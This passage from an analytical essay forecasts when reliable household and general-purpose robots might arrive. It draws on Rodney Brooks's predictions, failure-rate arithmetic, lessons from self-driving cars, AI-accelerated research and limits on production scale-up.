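The stages can therefore overlap. If millions of robots are already in use when the software becomes reliable, an update could make many of them useful within days, as long as their hands and sensors are good enough. Even slow robots could be useful. Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that is five times slower and works 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in four hours.

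### Who is making the predictions

Rodney Brooks has one of the longest public records of predictions about robots. He published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks kept his dates for a robot that can get around nearly any American home, despite steps and clutter. He expects a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He predicts that dexterous hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and adds "I hope!" to the later date.

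A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right than an ordinary forecast, because it comes true if nothing happens before the given date. It also doesn't mean Brooks expects the product in that year. He wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates might be too early because nobody had yet given the laboratory demonstration. He complained that the homes in company videos were film sets with wide walkways and no people.

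Two months later, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes. This came much closer to what Brooks wanted, though the robots did only three chores and none of the scored work involved stairs. The test weakens his reason for expecting further delay but doesn't contradict any of his dates.

Brooks is more pessimistic about hands. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he expects the dexterity of deployed robots to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that it may improve markedly. If he is right, embodied hard AI won't arrive before 2036, because many ordinary jobs need good hands. A robot that only tidies and folds laundry could still arrive well before then.

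Brooks has a commercial interest of his own, since he co-founded Robust AI, which sells non-humanoid warehouse robots. He also badly underestimated how soon software would learn to program. But he knows homes unusually well, because another company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

The heads of humanoid companies have a stronger incentive to predict early dates. Brooks cites one who said humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than five times as many as Bank of America expects companies to ship worldwide for all purposes by then. *Are humanoid robots creepy?* (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025) reports that Elon Musk won't receive his full pay package from Tesla until the company has sold a million humanoids. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2024) expected Tesla's robots to go on sale to American consumers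 in May 2029.

Investors also tend to assume that embodied AI will eventually succeed. Modar Alaoui, a venture capitalist who founded the Humanoids Summit, told Fortune (2025) that many researchers now expect humanoids or some other physical form of AI to "become the norm".

Caution from the same industry deserves more weight because it goes against the speaker's interest. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He said the idea was right but the technology wasn't ready. The comparison leaves some room for optimism, since Apple released the iPhone 14 years after the Newton.

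Academic researchers often name the conditions for embodied hard AI instead of predicting when it will arrive. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), for example, states that the speed of progress depends on high-quality training data and on how well developers combine foundation models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, robots could make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress, so some who chose the slow one may have expected much less.

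*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this part of the survey. Its author would put the chance of the slow scenario's abilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That seems far too low for the dishwasher task, since a video already shows Figure's robot emptying and reloading one, though the scenario also includes other abilities. The criticism is still sound, and the survey's results don't show how likely experts think a useful household robot is.

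### How long would it take to reach 99%?

Since the direct forecasts are so weak, it is worth working out what a given rate of progress would imply. Figure's robot failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Suppose developers can halve the failure rate every h years. The time needed to get from a failure rate of f₀ to f₁ is

t = h × log₂(f₀ / f₁)

Going from 44% to 1% takes log₂(44), or about 5.5 halvings. Going to 0.1% takes about 8.8.

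| Time per halving | Time to reach 1% failures | Time to reach 0.1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 3 years | About 4.5 years |
| 12 months | About 5.5 years | About 9 years |
| 24 months | About 11 years | About 17.5 years |

Counting from the September 2026 test, the robot would reach a 1% failure rate in 2029, 2032 or 2037, depending on how long failures take to halve. These dates are not a forecast, because nobody has established the halving time, or even that failures fall by a constant proportion.

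Two tests already described allow a very rough estimate of the rate of progress. OK-Robot failed in 41.5% of its single-object tasks in early 2024, and Figure's robot apparently failed with about 6% of its toys in September 2026. Between those tests, the failure rate halved 2.8 times in about 2.7 years, or roughly once a year. But two results from such different tests can't establish a trend.

Progress could also come in jumps. One change, pretraining on videos of people, cut the failure rate of Figure's robot from 92% to 44%. Finding another improvement of that size might take a month or ten years.

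The usual methods may not reduce some failures. Suppose that two of the 44 percentage points come from slips that the robot can't feel. Even if developers halved all the other failures every six months, the robot would still fail at least 2% of the time. If Brooks is right about touch, the curve should flatten in this way.

Finally, the calculation covers only three chores that the robots had trained for, so even the fastest row of the table gives no date for embodied hard AI. A robot with a 1% failure rate at towels, toys and beds would be a good product, but it might be unable to cook or to learn a neighbour's job. Epoch AI considers transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and advises against assuming such transfer where nobody has demonstrated it.

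### What self-driving cars suggest

Self-driving cars are the obvious precedent because they also have to act safely around people. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. People began to take the idea seriously after the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars. Brooks rode in a Google prototype on a California highway in 2012. Its successor, Waymo, now leads the American market, but Brooks still calls its scale tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone.

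Company forecasts from this period were very inaccurate. In his January scorecard, Brooks reproduces 20 predictions that circulated among executives in 2017. By his count, none of the 18 that were due by the end of 2025 had come true.

His count is strict, though. In 2018 he predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo offered something that looked and felt like one about eight years before that date, but Brooks doesn't accept it as driverless because remote workers help the cars.

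A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

A passenger can reasonably say that driverless taxis have arrived, though an engineer can reasonably disagree. People will probably have the same argument about the first useful household robot, especially if a remote operator has to help it twice a week.

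In some ways, household robots should be easier to develop than self-driving cars. A car at motorway speed can kill someone within a second, so it needs an extremely low failure rate. A robot on wheels can usually stop and ask for help, and a mistake such as a badly folded towel harms nobody. Developers of self-driving cars also spent much of the time after 1987 waiting for computer vision that worked well, which today's robots have from the start.

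In other ways, service robots have a harder job than self-driving cars. Brooks points out that a car has only three main controls (steering, engine and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints. Housework also requires physical contact, which cars mostly have to avoid. Roads have shared rules and reliable maps, and a taxi has only one task.

Robots that do a few chores could therefore become widespread while being much less reliable than robotaxis had to be, but a robot that can do almost any job may take longer to develop than self-driving cars did. The history of self-driving cars is a good reason to distrust announced dates, but we can't use it to work out a more accurate date.

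More generally, Brooks thinks a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, a finished product often takes another 20 years to spread, and a technology needs more than 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, he replied that people always believe their own time is different.

That reply is too hasty. His claim that software typically needs 20 years or more to spread is hard to reconcile with how fast programmers have adopted AI tools. Slow adoption is more plausible for hardware, which somebody has to build, deliver and repair.

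### Could AI speed up robotics?

AI can now do part of the research, which is the best reason to expect faster progress than with self-driving cars. Software agents can write training code, build simulations and search recordings for the cause of a failure. How much this helps depends on how much of the work is physical.

Suppose that a project to halve a robot's failures takes 12 months, with eight months of programming and analysis and four months of trials on real robots. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes

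8/10 + 4 = 4.8 months

and progress is 2.5 times as fast. The 5.5 halvings from 44% to 1% would then take a little over two years instead of five and a half. But even if the software work took no time at all, the trials would still take four months, so progress could never be more than three times as fast.

AI could also reduce the number of trials by choosing better experiments or improving simulation. But simulation is least reliable for physical contact, which robots most need to practise. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI will affect AI research, but those forecasts can't simply be applied to robotics because most AI research doesn't need robots.

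Rare failures are another reason to expect slower progress. Suppose that one home in 200 has something that defeats the robot, such as a mirrored wall that it takes for another room. A test in 30 homes would miss the problem with probability

0.995^30 ≈ 86%

The company would need to test about 600 homes to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. It would then have to fix the problem without causing new ones, and other homes would have different problems.

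Robots that customers already use would find such cases much faster. Of 10,000 homes, about 50 would have the mirrored wall, and the company might hear about several of them on the first day. Customers booked 10,000 NEOs in five days, so a fleet this large is realistic within a few years. It would regularly supply training data on rare events, which is the strongest argument for fast progress.

Learning from a fleet of robots works only if people keep using them while they are still unreliable. Remote operators make that possible but expensive, and owners may refuse to share recordings from their bedrooms. Waymo's cars gather a great deal of data from real streets and still need help. A fleet would probably make robots reliable at common chores considerably sooner, but it would help less with jobs that nobody has yet asked them to do.

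### If general AI in software comes first

Software is well ahead of robots. If it stays ahead, a company could announce AGI that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition years before anyone could buy a robot that clears the table.

Office work would then change before most physical work. An AI system might design a house in an afternoon, but people would still have to lay the bricks, and cheaper designs could increase the demand for bricklayers. Workers might also take instructions from software. Someone with little training could repair a boiler wearing a camera and an earpiece while an AI system explained each step. Experience in a trade might be worth less, even if people to do the physical work remained scarce.

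Such work would also produce recordings of skilled jobs from the worker's point of view, with an instruction attached to every step. Robot developers now pay people to make recordings like these, so the work that people do under AI direction could help train robots to take it over.

General software would solve some of the problems in robotics. In the tests that required robots to find hidden information, most failures came from poor decisions, and software that reasons much better should avoid many of these failures. It might also invent better learning methods or design a better hand. But trials on real objects would still take time, and a robot would still have to react just as quickly when a plate slips.

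Even with perfect robot software, companies would still have to make enough robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume a sudden leap in what robots can do. Demand would be nearly unlimited, since billions of people do physical work, but companies can't copy robots the way they copy software. They have to build factories and find parts suppliers.

If companies made 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, as Bank of America forecasts, and production then doubled every year, the total made would pass 100 million during 2036. But doubling every year is extremely fast for complicated machines. Brooks was astonished that SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years. If robot production grew at that rate after 2030, the total would not pass 100 million until 2040. Most households would therefore wait years for a robot after the software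 was ready, unless companies built the factories before knowing that the software would work.
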